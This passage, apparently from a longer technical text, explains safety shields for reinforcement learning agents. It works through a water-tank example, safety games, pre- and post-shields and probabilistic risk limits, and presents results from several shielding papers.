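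An agent that learns its symbols from experience will tend to find the ones that help it succeed, which may not include the ones needed to limit harm. The file-deleting agent can free disk space without representing whether a file has a backup, but the rule that protects the user's documents depends on that fact. Someone who knows what the user would mind losing still has to supply the symbol for it.

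## A shield that blocks unsafe actions: the water tank

TDM's planner sets where each subtask begins and ends, and a neural network chooses every action in between. A shield checks each of those actions before the agent carries it out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) showed how to compute a shield from a safety specification and a rough model of the environment. Their running example is a hot-water tank, which is small enough to work through by hand.

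The agent controls the valve that lets water into the tank. A heater keeps the water warm, and the agent has to learn to keep the heater's energy use low. The designers don't know how energy use depends on the water level, but they do know how fast the level can change. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second and a closed valve lets in none, while between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out.

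The specification has four rules, which in the notation of temporal logic look roughly like this:

```
always (level > 0)
always (level < 100)
always (if the valve is open now and closed next,
        it stays closed for the two seconds after that)
always (if the valve is closed now and open next,
        it stays open for the two seconds after that)
```

All four rules are safety properties. The first two keep the tank from running dry or overflowing, and the other two limit wear on the valve by making it hold each new setting for at least three seconds.

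### Working out the limits

A filter that looked only one second ahead would allow some unsafe actions. Suppose the tank holds 97 litres and the agent chooses to open the valve. After one second the tank holds at most 99 litres, so the filter would allow the action. But the valve then has to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank may overflow before the valve can close.

The shield therefore has to account for everything an action commits the agent to. The level is easiest to count in whole litres, rounded down, so the permitted readings run from 1 to 99. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and none flow out, so the level rises by 3 × 2 = 6 litres. A tank at 93 litres would reach 99, which is still allowed, but one at 94 would reach 100 and overflow, so the shield must forbid opening the valve above 93 litres.

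Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which the level can fall by 3 × 1 = 3 litres. From 4 litres it could fall to 1, which is allowed, but from 3 it could fall to 0, which is not. So the shield must forbid closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres.

A valve that has already been closed for three seconds may stay closed at 3 or even 2 litres, because the agent can open it at any moment. Once it is open, the level can't fall, since at least as much water flows in as out. The valve has to open at 1 litre, and then it has to stay open until the tank holds 4. Alshiekh and colleagues give the limits of 4 and 93, and the same arithmetic supplies the rest of the shield:

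| Valve | Level in litres | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| closed for at least 3 seconds | 1 | opening only |
| | 2–93 | either setting |
| | 94–99 | staying closed only |
| open for at least 3 seconds | 1–3 | staying open only |
| | 4–97 | either setting |
| | 98–99 | closing only |
| changed less than 3 seconds ago | any | keeping the current setting |

The agent can operate the valve freely when the tank holds between 4 and 93 litres and the valve has not moved for three seconds. It can therefore search most of the tank's range for the level that uses the least energy.

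### The tank as a game

For a more complicated system, nobody could work out such a table by hand, so Alshiekh and colleagues compute it. They first turn the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events happen. The tank's automaton needs six states to track whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more. Any event that breaks a rule leads to an extra error state.

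A second automaton is the abstraction of the environment. It has 100 states, one for each litre, and describes how the water level can move between them. In one second, the level can stay the same or rise by up to 2 litres if the valve is open, and stay the same or fall by 1 litre if it is closed. The abstraction doesn't include probabilities, and it leaves out the heater because the four rules don't concern energy use.

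Combining the two automata gives 6 × 100 = 600 states, each pairing a valve state with a level. The researchers add one state for all broken rules and one "paradise" state for level changes the abstraction rules out, which brings the total to 602.

They treat these states as the board of a two-player game. In each round the agent sets the valve, and its opponent, the environment, picks any change in level that the abstraction allows. The agent wins if play never reaches the error state. This is a safety game, and its winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every possible case, including the very unlikely ones.

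*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), describes how a computer finds the winning region by working backward from the set of unsafe states. The computer adds to this set every state from which the environment can reach it in one move, whatever the agent does, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The added states are dangerous, and all remaining states are winning.

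In the tank, the search ends quickly:

1. The first round adds six states. In four of them, the valve has been open for only one or two seconds and the tank holds 98 or 99 litres. In the other two, the valve has been closed for only one or two seconds and the tank holds 1 litre.
2. The second round adds three states from which the environment can force play into the first six. The valve has been open for one second with 96 or 97 litres in the tank, or closed for one second with 2 litres.
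3. The third round adds nothing. In every other state the agent either has a safe choice or can safely finish the three seconds.

So there are only nine dangerous states with a permitted water level. The shield follows directly from the winning region W:

allowed actions in state g = {a : every state that can follow g and a lies in W}

For example, opening the valve at 94 litres can lead to a state where the valve has been open for one second and the tank holds 96 litres. That state is dangerous, so the shield forbids the action.

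Sometimes the search leaves no winning states, so no shield exists. If the valve had to hold each setting for 50 seconds, opening it at 1 litre could bring the level to 101 litres. Keeping it closed would let the tank run dry, and an open valve would eventually have to close, which leads back to the same problem. Könighofer and colleagues advise designers in this position to lower the safety requirement if they can.

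### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct, meaning that the agent never breaks the specification and always has at least one action available. The run begins in the winning region. By definition, every state in that region offers at least one action that keeps the run inside it, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only such actions, so the run never leaves the region and never reaches the error state, which lies outside it. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so it holds for a trained agent, an untrained one and one that acts at random.

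The proof assumes that the abstraction covers everything that can happen in the tank. If a burst pipe let in 5 litres a second, the game would enter the paradise state, which counts as a win for the agent because the model was wrong. The shield would allow every action from then on. A later section deals with wrong models.

The second theorem concerns minimal interference, meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it has to. Suppose it forbids opening the valve at 94 litres. The abstraction then permits some finite sequence of environment moves that leads to an overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an imaginary tank in which every permitted change of level has a probability above zero. This tank fits the abstraction and everything the agent has observed so far, so the real tank might behave the same way. In the imaginary tank, opening the valve creates a chance of overflow that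 no later action can remove. Any shield that allowed the action would therefore be unsafe if the real tank did behave this way.

"Minimal" here means minimal given the abstraction. If at least half a litre flowed out of the real tank every second, the level would rise by at most 4.5 litres in three seconds, and opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless. The shield would still forbid it, because the designers allowed for an outflow of zero.

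The shield does not interfere with an agent that would never break the rules in any environment the abstraction allows. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) calls such shields maximally permissive, and proves that no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive when the specification allows a small probability of harm.

### Before or after the agent

Designers can put a shield before or after the agent, and both kinds use the same winning region. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step, and the agent picks one. A post-shield lets the agent pick any action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

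| | Shield before the agent | Shield after the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output | a list of safe actions | one action |
| Who makes the final choice | the agent | the shield, if the agent's choice is unsafe |
| Requirement | a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions | none |
| Main drawback | hard to add to some algorithms | can confuse learning |

Several common algorithms, including PPO and deep Q-learning, have "masked" versions that accept such a list, which makes a pre-shield easy to add. A post-shield also works with a trained agent that can no longer change, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

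The theorem on minimal interference establishes when a post-shield replaces the agent's action, but not which action it should choose instead. In the basic construction, the replacement is any fixed safe action. A two-way valve leaves only one alternative, but a drone that may not fly north could turn east, turn back or land. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranking of several actions, so the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. Könighofer and colleagues also mention choosing the safe action most similar to the original.

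### Which action gets the reward

Suppose the tank holds 3 litres, the valve is open, and the agent tries to close it. A post-shield keeps the valve open, and the environment returns a reward for keeping it open. If the agent credited that reward only to closing the valve, it would learn a false connection between actions and results. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield chose.

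Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for the agent to learn from its rejected proposal. It can record a punishment for the proposal, and so learn that closing the valve at 3 litres is a bad idea without ever running the tank dry. Or it can record the same reward for the rejected action as for the replacement. Closing the valve and leaving it open then look equally good at 3 litres, so the final policy may well propose closing it.

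The shield makes such a proposal harmless, but it has to stay on after training because the tank could run dry within three seconds without it. Punishment doesn't remove this need, since the agent may not have met every dangerous situation or learned the right lesson from it. An agent behind a pre-shield never tries the forbidden actions, so it learns nothing about their consequences. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the quadrotor they had trained, none of its flights were safe.

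If a shield behaves consistently, it and the environment together form a new MDP, in which some actions are missing or have different effects. Any learning algorithm that converges on MDPs in general therefore also converges on this one, and it finds the best policy that the shield permits.

This argument requires that the shield's way of choosing replacements stay fixed and that the agent be able to see the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the tank, the agent therefore needs to know how long ago the valve last moved. Otherwise, the same action at the same water level would sometimes work and sometimes not, for no reason the agent could detect. A post-shield can protect an agent that knows nothing about it, but the proof of convergence doesn't generally cover such an agent. It does if the shield needs no memory, for instance when the only rule is to stay out of certain places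 and the agent can see where it is.

### What shielding did to learning in the first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on several small problems:

| Task | What the shield enforced | Time to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | no crashes; no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | no violations; faster learning |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | no crashes into walls or the opponent | 0.6 seconds | no violations; best route found with one of the shielded set-ups |
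| Simulated car circling a block | no crashes into walls | 2 seconds | no crashes; faster learning |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface early without a rescued diver | not reported | no violations; learning about the same |
| Water tank | the four rules above | under 1 second | best policy found much sooner |

The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. In the 9 × 9 grid, the researchers also tried giving an agent a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield. That agent never reached the highest reward, but the shielded agent did.

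The agent learned faster in the grids partly because of extra updates, not just safety. Whenever the shield rejected a proposal, the agent updated its estimates for the rejected actions as well as for the one carried out. An agent that ranked three actions could therefore learn about four at once if the shield rejected all three. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for rejected ones found the shortest route. Agents that proposed one action at a time, or that received punishments, settled for a worse route.

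These experiments date from the early years of deep reinforcement learning, and their conditions were easy for the shields. In the grids, the abstraction matched the environment exactly. In *Seaquest*, the agent learned from the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the game's simulator. The experiments therefore show that the method works when the model is right and the shield has the facts it needs, but they don't test it when either condition fails.

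### A drone that takes no risks

Könighofer and colleagues repeated the comparison with a more recent algorithm, a masked version of PPO. A simulated drone had to deliver a package across a grid without hitting a building or a second drone. The researchers modelled the second drone as an opponent that tries to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however that drone flies. The learning drone received a reward for reaching its target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step.

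Over five training runs, the shielded drone never collided. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward, but it took several times as long and collided many times while learning. Könighofer and colleagues explain that avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and because the shield handled that, the learner only had to find its way to the target.

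Blocking unsafe actions can also make a learner perform worse. A second grid had no other drone, but in each cell the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course. The quickest route ran through a gap between buildings, where the wind could always push the drone into a wall. A shield that forbade all risk over the next 20 steps therefore made it fly around the buildings. The drone learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward than under shields that tolerated a small risk.

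Könighofer and colleagues give two more general reasons why a shield may slow learning. An agent that never sees unsafe states may learn its task less well, since experience of failure can help it generalise. A post-shield that keeps overwriting actions also reduces the variety of actions the agent tries. Neither effect changes the safety guarantee, but each can make the agent perform its task less well.

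### Factories, mazes and traffic lights

The idea of limiting a system by forbidding some of its actions long predates its use in reinforcement learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, developed it for systems such as factories, where events occur one after another at unpredictable times. Their theory divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down. In the tank, the shield can control the valve's position but not the flow of water.

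A supervisor can disable events but cannot force them, although when a valve has only two settings, forbidding one amounts to forcing the other. Ramadge and Wonham looked for the supervisor that keeps the system within its specification while disabling as little as possible. They proved that there is always a single best answer, though in some cases it is to allow nothing. Minimal interference in a shield is a version of the same idea.

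Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, illustrates the theory with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door can be used by only one of the animals, and the supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never be in the same room, and they must always be able to return to the rooms where they started. When both are in their starting rooms, the computed solution lets either one leave and then locks the other in. If the mouse is out, it may visit only rooms from which it can get back. Requiring that a return always be possible goes beyond safety, and a later section covers such goals.

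Meanwhile, computer scientists were studying reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a program that responds correctly to every possible input. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2017) write that the two communities had worked on their problems largely separately. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, their paper, formally connects the two. Rüdiger Ehlers also worked on the water tank example.

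The word "shield" comes from the second tradition. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to protect hardware too complex to verify. Their example is a controller for traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may take account of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather, but only three rules are critical: the two roads never have a green light at the same time, both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both are red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. A shield that enforces these rules can be small, and engineers can certify it without analysing the controller.

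The third rule was difficult to apply. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller wrongly turns both lights green. The shield can correct this by turning one or both lights red, but it has no way to determine which of these was intended. If it picks the wrong one, it may misjudge the next command and interfere more than necessary. Bloem and colleagues had the shield keep track of each possibility until later commands showed which was right. They also limited how long it could keep deviating after a single error.

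Alshiekh and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having the shield track the action that was carried out, rather than the one the agent intended. For the water tank, the shield tracks whether the valve is open or closed. This approach suits a learning agent, which observes the result and chooses again at the next step.

### What can be computed

Finding the winning region takes time proportional to the size of the game, so a game with 602 states is easy to solve. But the number of states grows quickly as tanks are added. If a second tank drew on the same supply, so that a rule had to cover both, the game would have about 600² = 360,000 states. With three tanks it would have 216 million, and with four about 130 billion. Ramadge and Wonham faced the same problem in 1989. Their algorithms took a reasonable time for a given number of states, but the number of states could grow exponentially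 with the number of machines in the factory.

Shields are much easier to compute when designers leave out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the tank's heater. A drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the customer's location. Designers can also compute a separate shield for each rule and run the shields together, but conflicting rules may leave the agent with no allowed action. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

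Until recently, using a shield also took a good deal of engineering. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write that this kept most researchers away. Their program for computing shields, Tempest, ran from the command line, while most reinforcement learning work uses the programming language Python. Users had to extract a table of results from Tempest and write their own code to connect it to the learner.

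Tempestpy, the Python library that Pranger and Könighofer introduce, reduces this to a few lines of code. The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and the highest acceptable risk, which is zero for an absolute shield. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. It then wraps the environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield that works with standard learning software. If a state has no safe action, the pre-shield allows only the least risky actions.

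In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without being caught by a patrolling adversary. With a zero-risk shield, it soon learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary. Without one, it never learned to avoid the adversary properly, and the number of times it was caught kept rising throughout training. This result is more striking than the one with the two drones, where the unshielded learner eventually matched the shielded one.

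Writing the model is now the hardest part. MiniGridSafe, a library of grid worlds introduced in the same paper, generates models of its own worlds automatically, and Tempestpy can use them directly. For other environments, the user has to write the model in PRISM, a specialised modelling language, and supply a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. This is the grounding problem again, and Tempestpy can't check that the translation is right. Tempest also stores each state of the model individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic methods, which can represent large sets of states compactly.

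## Accepting a small risk: shields with a probability limit

The water tank's shield rules out harm completely, because its designers could list everything that might happen to the water level. In other systems, harm can't be ruled out. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that shares its airspace: if another aircraft flies erratically enough, no manoeuvre makes a collision impossible. Sensors and motors also fail occasionally. A model that leaves out these failures is too optimistic, but a zero-risk shield that includes them must assume they can happen at any moment, which may leave no safe action to allow.

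Even when zero risk is attainable, requiring it can leave the agent with almost no choices. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Linus Heck and colleagues applied several shields to an agent that crosses a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. The zero-risk shield allowed 2 per cent of the agent's choices, or about one choice in each run of 50 steps.

The alternative is to accept harm with some small probability. The model is then an MDP with known probabilities instead of a game against an opponent, and the designers set a limit on the probability of harm. They also have to decide whether the limit applies to one action or to a whole run, because small risks add up. If every step carries an independent risk q, the risk over n steps is

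1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each step carries a 1 per cent risk, the total risk is 18 per cent over 20 steps, 63 per cent over 100 and almost 100 per cent over 1,000. Keeping the total over 100 steps to 1 per cent would limit the risk at each step to about 0.01 per cent. Because any constant risk becomes a certainty given unlimited time, Könighofer and colleagues often count risk over a fixed number of steps, such as the length of the mission, the life of the battery or the duration of a safety procedure.

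### The probabilistic shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, gave every action in every state a number:

val(s, a) = the lowest probability of harm the agent can still achieve after taking action a in state s

A model checker, which is a program that computes such probabilities from a model, works these numbers out in advance. The word "lowest" matters, because it means that the number assumes the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. The shield compares each action with the safest one available and allows a if

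δ × val(s, a) ≤ the smallest val of any action in s

Here δ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1, not a probability of harm. At 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it allows everything. At 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, so if the safest action has a 2 per cent risk, the limit is 4 per cent.

Because the test is relative, at least one action always passes it, even in a state where every action is dangerous. A fixed limit on risk could leave the agent with no action at all. But if the safest action has zero risk, any multiple of that risk is also zero, so the shield forbids all risk, however small, at every setting of δ above zero.

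Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts, and on a simulated warehouse where fork-lifts must not meet in narrow aisles. They estimated how the ghosts and the other fork-lifts behave by watching them in smaller settings. They limited the shield to the next ten steps because, over an unlimited time, the probability of harm was often 1 whatever the player did, and errors in the estimated behaviour would have grown with every further step.

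The full model of the classic maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, mainly because it records which dots are left. To compute the shield, the researchers left out the dots, which don't affect safety, and this reduced the model to about 10¹² states. They then split the work into many models of about a million states each and handled one ghost at a time. Computing the shield for the largest maze still took about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

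The results below are averages over 300 training games. Winning a game earned 500 points and losing it cost 500.

| Test | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 maze, 1 ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 maze, 2 ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 maze, 3 ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 maze, 4 ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |
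| Warehouse, 8 crossings shielded | −186 | 420 | 16% | 71% |

The shield raised the score in every test, and in the warehouse the score rose with each additional crossing the shield covered. The table is much weaker evidence of safety, though. A game of *Pac-Man* ends only when the player collects every dot or a ghost catches it, so every game the player didn't win ended in capture. Ghosts caught the shielded player in 16 per cent of games in the smallest maze, 93 per cent with three ghosts and every game in the largest maze.

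Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon is too short to keep the player from being surrounded. Handling one ghost at a time may have contributed, since the safest escape from one ghost can lead straight to another.

### The windy drone

Könighofer and colleagues use a simpler test with a fixed threshold ε. An action is safe if, after taking it, the agent can still keep the probability of harm over the next h steps at or below ε. They compared shields with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 against an unshielded agent on the windy grid from the previous section, where each cell has a 5 per cent chance of a gust and the horizon is 20 steps.

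| Shield | Route the drone learned |
|---|---|
| none | the shortest and narrowest, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | still between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls |
| ε = 0 | the long way around the buildings |

Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. With either shield that tolerated some risk, the drone also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield. These shields removed the most dangerous routes from the search but left a short route open.

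The crash risks explain why the routes differ. Where a single gust can push the drone into a wall, the risk is at least 5 per cent, so a threshold of 0.03 forbids the move. One cell further out, a crash would take two gusts in a row, with a probability of about 0.25 per cent, which is below the threshold. The best threshold therefore depends on the map and the wind, and a designer can't work out from a demonstration on one map which value to choose elsewhere.

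### A limit on each action and a limit on the whole run

Both shields check one action at a time, on the assumption that the agent will be careful afterwards, but nothing enforces this. The check at the next step relies on the same assumption, so the agent can take another risk.

Heck and colleagues show the problem with a small example, which can be pictured as a drone flying past three buildings. At each of the first two, the drone can take a short cut with a 10 per cent chance of a crash or a detour with no risk. At the third, the chance of a crash is 10 per cent whatever the drone does. Suppose the limit on the chance of a crash over the whole flight is 20 per cent.

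| Short cuts taken | Risk over the whole flight |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| one | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| two | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |

The third building makes a zero-risk shield impossible. A local test with a threshold of 0.2 allows the first short cut, since the total risk would be 0.19 if the drone flew carefully afterwards. If the drone survives and reaches the second building, its remaining risk with another short cut is again 0.19, so the test allows that too. The drone can therefore pass every check while taking both short cuts, even though the total risk of doing so, measured from the start, exceeds the limit.

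Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make harm very likely under their shield. They consider a stricter test based on the worst possible decisions after each action instead of the best. That test would give a real guarantee, but it could leave the agent with no allowed action.

Könighofer and colleagues defend the local test on other grounds. They argue that if an agent has taken a risk and come through unharmed, a shield should let it take the same risk again, as long as the agent could still meet the safety requirement from where it is now. A shield that refuses would restrict the agent because of a danger that has already passed. They add that methods that track past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They accept the drawback that an agent may take the risk at every step and fail to meet the limit.

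The disagreement is about whether to measure risk from the current moment or from take-off. For a decision in mid-flight, only the dangers ahead matter. But an operator who has promised that at most one flight in five will crash has to measure it from take-off. If every drone that survives one short cut then takes another, that promise fails because the risks accumulate.

### Why no shield can have both properties

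With a limit of zero, a shield can guarantee safety and also leave alone every agent that was safe already, as Alshiekh and colleagues proved. Heck and colleagues ask for the same two properties with a limit ν on the probability of harm in a run:

- *Strong safety*: whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded agent causes harm with a probability of at most ν.
- *Strong permissiveness*: if a policy would cause harm with a probability of at most ν without a shield, the shield never changes any of its choices.

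Their theorem shows that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP on which no shield has both properties. This holds even for shields that store the entire run so far, including the probability with which the agent chose each earlier action.

The proof is short. Take a limit of 0.5 and an MDP with the states *start*, *left*, *right*, *harm* and *safety*. From the start, chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side the agent has a harmless action, which leads to safety, and a harmful one, which leads to harm. Three policies matter:

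| Policy | On the left | On the right | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | harmful | harmful | 1 |
| Left-risk | harmful | harmless | 0.5 |
| Right-risk | harmless | harmful | 0.5 |

The reckless policy breaks the limit, so a safe shield has to change that policy's choice on at least one side. Suppose it changes the choice on the left. If the agent follows the left-risk policy instead and ends up on the left by chance, the shield receives exactly the same information as before: the same start, the same move to the left and the same harmful proposal. It has to respond in the same way, so it changes a choice of the left-risk policy, which was within the limit. The same argument applies to the right-risk policy if the shield changes the reckless policy's choice on the right, so in both cases the shield interferes with a safe policy.

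To do better, the shield would need information about what the agent would have done on the other side, which a single run never provides. With a limit of zero, the shield doesn't need this information, because a harmful action on either side exceeds the limit by itself.

For other limits, only the first step changes. With a limit of 0.1, this step takes the agent left with probability 0.05, right with 0.05, directly to harm with 0.05 and directly to safety with 0.85. A policy that is harmful on one side has a total risk of exactly 0.1, and one that is harmful on both sides has a risk of 0.15. For a general limit ν, each side has probability x, the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2, and the direct route to harm has probability ν − x.

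The theorem doesn't imply that every task has this problem. On the flight past three buildings, a drone that never chooses at random could have a perfect shield. The shield would only need to store whether the drone took the first short cut. If the drone sometimes chooses at random at the first building, its flight splits into two possible branches and the problem returns.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

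Since no shield can have both properties in general, Heck and colleagues designed one shield for each. Both must assume how the agent would have acted in the branches that the current run did not take. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible, and the pessimistic shield assumes that it would have acted as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk. For each choice so far, it takes the amount by which the choice raised the lowest achievable risk, and multiplies this by the probability of getting that far along the path:

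incurred risk = Σ Pr(path up to step k) × (lowest risk after choice k − lowest risk before it)

The budget is the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. On the flight past three buildings, with a limit of 0.2, it is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Suppose the drone tosses a coin at the first building to decide between the short cut and the detour. If it is careful afterwards, its risk is 0.19 with the short cut and 0.1 with the detour, so

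incurred risk = 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.045

This is within the budget of 0.1, so the shield allows the coin toss.

Continuing the calculation to the second building shows how the shield can fail. The drone arrives there after a short cut with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and another short cut would add 0.45 × 0.09 to the risk, for a total of 0.0855. It arrives after a detour with probability 0.5, and a short cut would then bring the total to 0.09. Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield allows the short cut in both cases. But a drone that always takes it has an overall risk of 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, which is over the limit. This happens because the shield's calculation on each branch includes that branch's risk but treats the drone as careful on the other.

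The pessimistic shield instead starts from the highest possible risk, 0.271, and tracks how much the agent's choices have reduced it. The agent must reduce it by 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 before the shield allows it to choose freely. The coin toss would reduce it by only 0.0405, to 0.2305, so the shield blocks the toss and sends the drone on the detour. The detour reduces the highest possible risk by 0.081, which is enough for the shield to allow the second short cut. The flight then has a total risk of 0.19. But the shield would also have stopped a drone that planned to take the first short cut and skip the second, although the risk of that plan was also 0.19.

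Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic shield to a presumption of innocence and the pessimistic shield to a presumption of guilt. The optimistic shield steps in only when no safe policy could have made the choices it has seen, so it never changes a safe policy. The pessimistic shield steps in whenever an unsafe policy could have made those choices, and it always keeps the agent within the limit.

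Neither shield did well in the experiments. The pessimistic shield allowed hardly anything that a zero-risk shield would forbid. The optimistic shield had a limit of 1 per cent, but it blocked none of the choices of an agent that moved at random around a drone grid, and the agent caused harm with a probability of 27 per cent. This happened because the probability of any particular path becomes tiny after a few steps when an agent acts at random, so the formula adds almost nothing to the incurred risk, even for a very dangerous choice.

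### Saturated shields

In the example with two sides, the optimistic shield allows the harmful action on both and the pessimistic shield allows it on neither. A designer could do better by deciding in advance to allow it on one side only. The resulting shield is safe, but making it any more permissive would make it unsafe. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated.

This example has infinitely many saturated shields. For any number p between 0 and 1, a shield can allow the harmful action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. None of these shields is more permissive than another, because each allows policies that the others forbid. The mathematics doesn't determine how much risk to allow on each side, so someone has to choose.

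The researchers prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit. It can be computed for MDPs without loops, but the general proof relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that implies an object exists without giving a way to construct it. They therefore build shields that come closer and closer to a saturated one.

### Building a shield from experience

The construction uses a log of what an agent has done or tried to do. Each entry pairs a history with the choice the agent made at that point.

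1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry from the log and add it to the list of allowed choices, along with the choices that lead up to it.
3. Compute the highest risk that any agent could reach under the enlarged shield.
4. Keep the new entry if this risk is within the limit, and otherwise remove it.

Every shield in the sequence is safe and at least as permissive as the one before. The order of the log matters because an early entry of little use to the agent can block a valuable one later. In the example with two sides, if a harmful choice on the left comes first, the shield accepts it and has no allowance left for one on the right.

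The designers can build such a shield offline from an existing log, or online while the agent is working. The online version starts with the safest actions and updates the shield after every episode. It blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, and may allow it from the next episode on.

Heck and colleagues prove that it is unsafe to update the shield at every step, even though the agent would then not have to wait. Whichever side the agent landed on, it could propose the harmful action there, and the shield would accept it because it had accepted nothing on the other side. The agent could therefore cause harm in every run. A shield that changes only between episodes divides the allowance between the two sides before chance picks one.

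### What the guarantee costs

The experiments used four models: the grid with the pit (5 × 3 cells), a power manager that tries to serve as many requests as it can before its battery runs out, and two drone deliveries on grids of 13 × 8 and 21 × 15 cells. Each model had a greedy agent trained without regard for safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. With three limits for each agent, this made 36 settings.

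Zero risk was attainable in all four models, so the 2020 shield, whose test is relative, behaved exactly like the zero-risk shield. Heck and colleagues therefore also tested an additive version, which allows an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action by no more than a fixed amount. The table shows, in per cent, the probability of harm under each shield and the share of choices it allowed. The memoryless shield is an offline shield that looks only at the current state.

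| Model and agent | Risk without shield | Limit | Zero-risk | Additive | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit grid, greedy | 12.5 | 10 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 10.0 / 20 | 10.0 / 20 | 0 / 2 |
| Power manager, greedy | 47.9 | 1 | 0 / 77 | 47.9 / 100 | 1.0 / 79 | 1.0 / 79 | 0.9 / 79 |
| Small drone grid, greedy | 24.0 | 20 | 0 / 21 | 24.0 / 100 | 16.0 / 54 | 20.0 / 66 | 5.4 / 24 |
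| Small drone grid, timid | 1.4 | 20 | 0 / 55 | 1.4 / 100 | 0.9 / 81 | 1.1 / 86 | 0.1 / 64 |
| Small drone grid, random | 96.2 | 20 | 0 / 72 | 5.2 / 84 | 0 / 72 | 0 / 72 | 2.7 / 81 |
| Large drone grid, greedy | 91.2 | 20 | 0 / 16 | 13.9 / 92 | 19.7 / 73 | 20.0 / 74 | 0 / 16 |

The additive shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 settings. The worst case was the greedy power manager, which had a limit of 1 per cent and caused harm with a probability of 47.9 per cent. The shield didn't block any of its choices because each one added too little risk to fail the local test, even though the risks together far exceeded the limit.

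The online and offline shields stayed within the limit everywhere, and in most settings they allowed more choices than any other safe shield. But guaranteeing the limit can mean blocking choices unnecessarily. Without a shield, the timid drone's risk was 1.4 per cent, well under the limit of 20, yet the offline shield blocked about one in seven of its choices and the online shield about one in five. The additive shield correctly did not interfere. On the large grid, the additive shield also happened to stay within the limit, and it allowed the greedy drone 92 per cent of its choices, against 74 per cent for the offline shield.

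For the random drone, the online and offline shields were no better than the zero-risk shield. An agent that acts at random seldom repeats a long history, so even a log of a million steps is little help in predicting the next run. The memoryless shield did better here because it can apply what it has accepted in one run to every later visit to the same state. On the pit grid with a limit of 10 per cent, it did worse because it couldn't account for the risks the agent had already taken.

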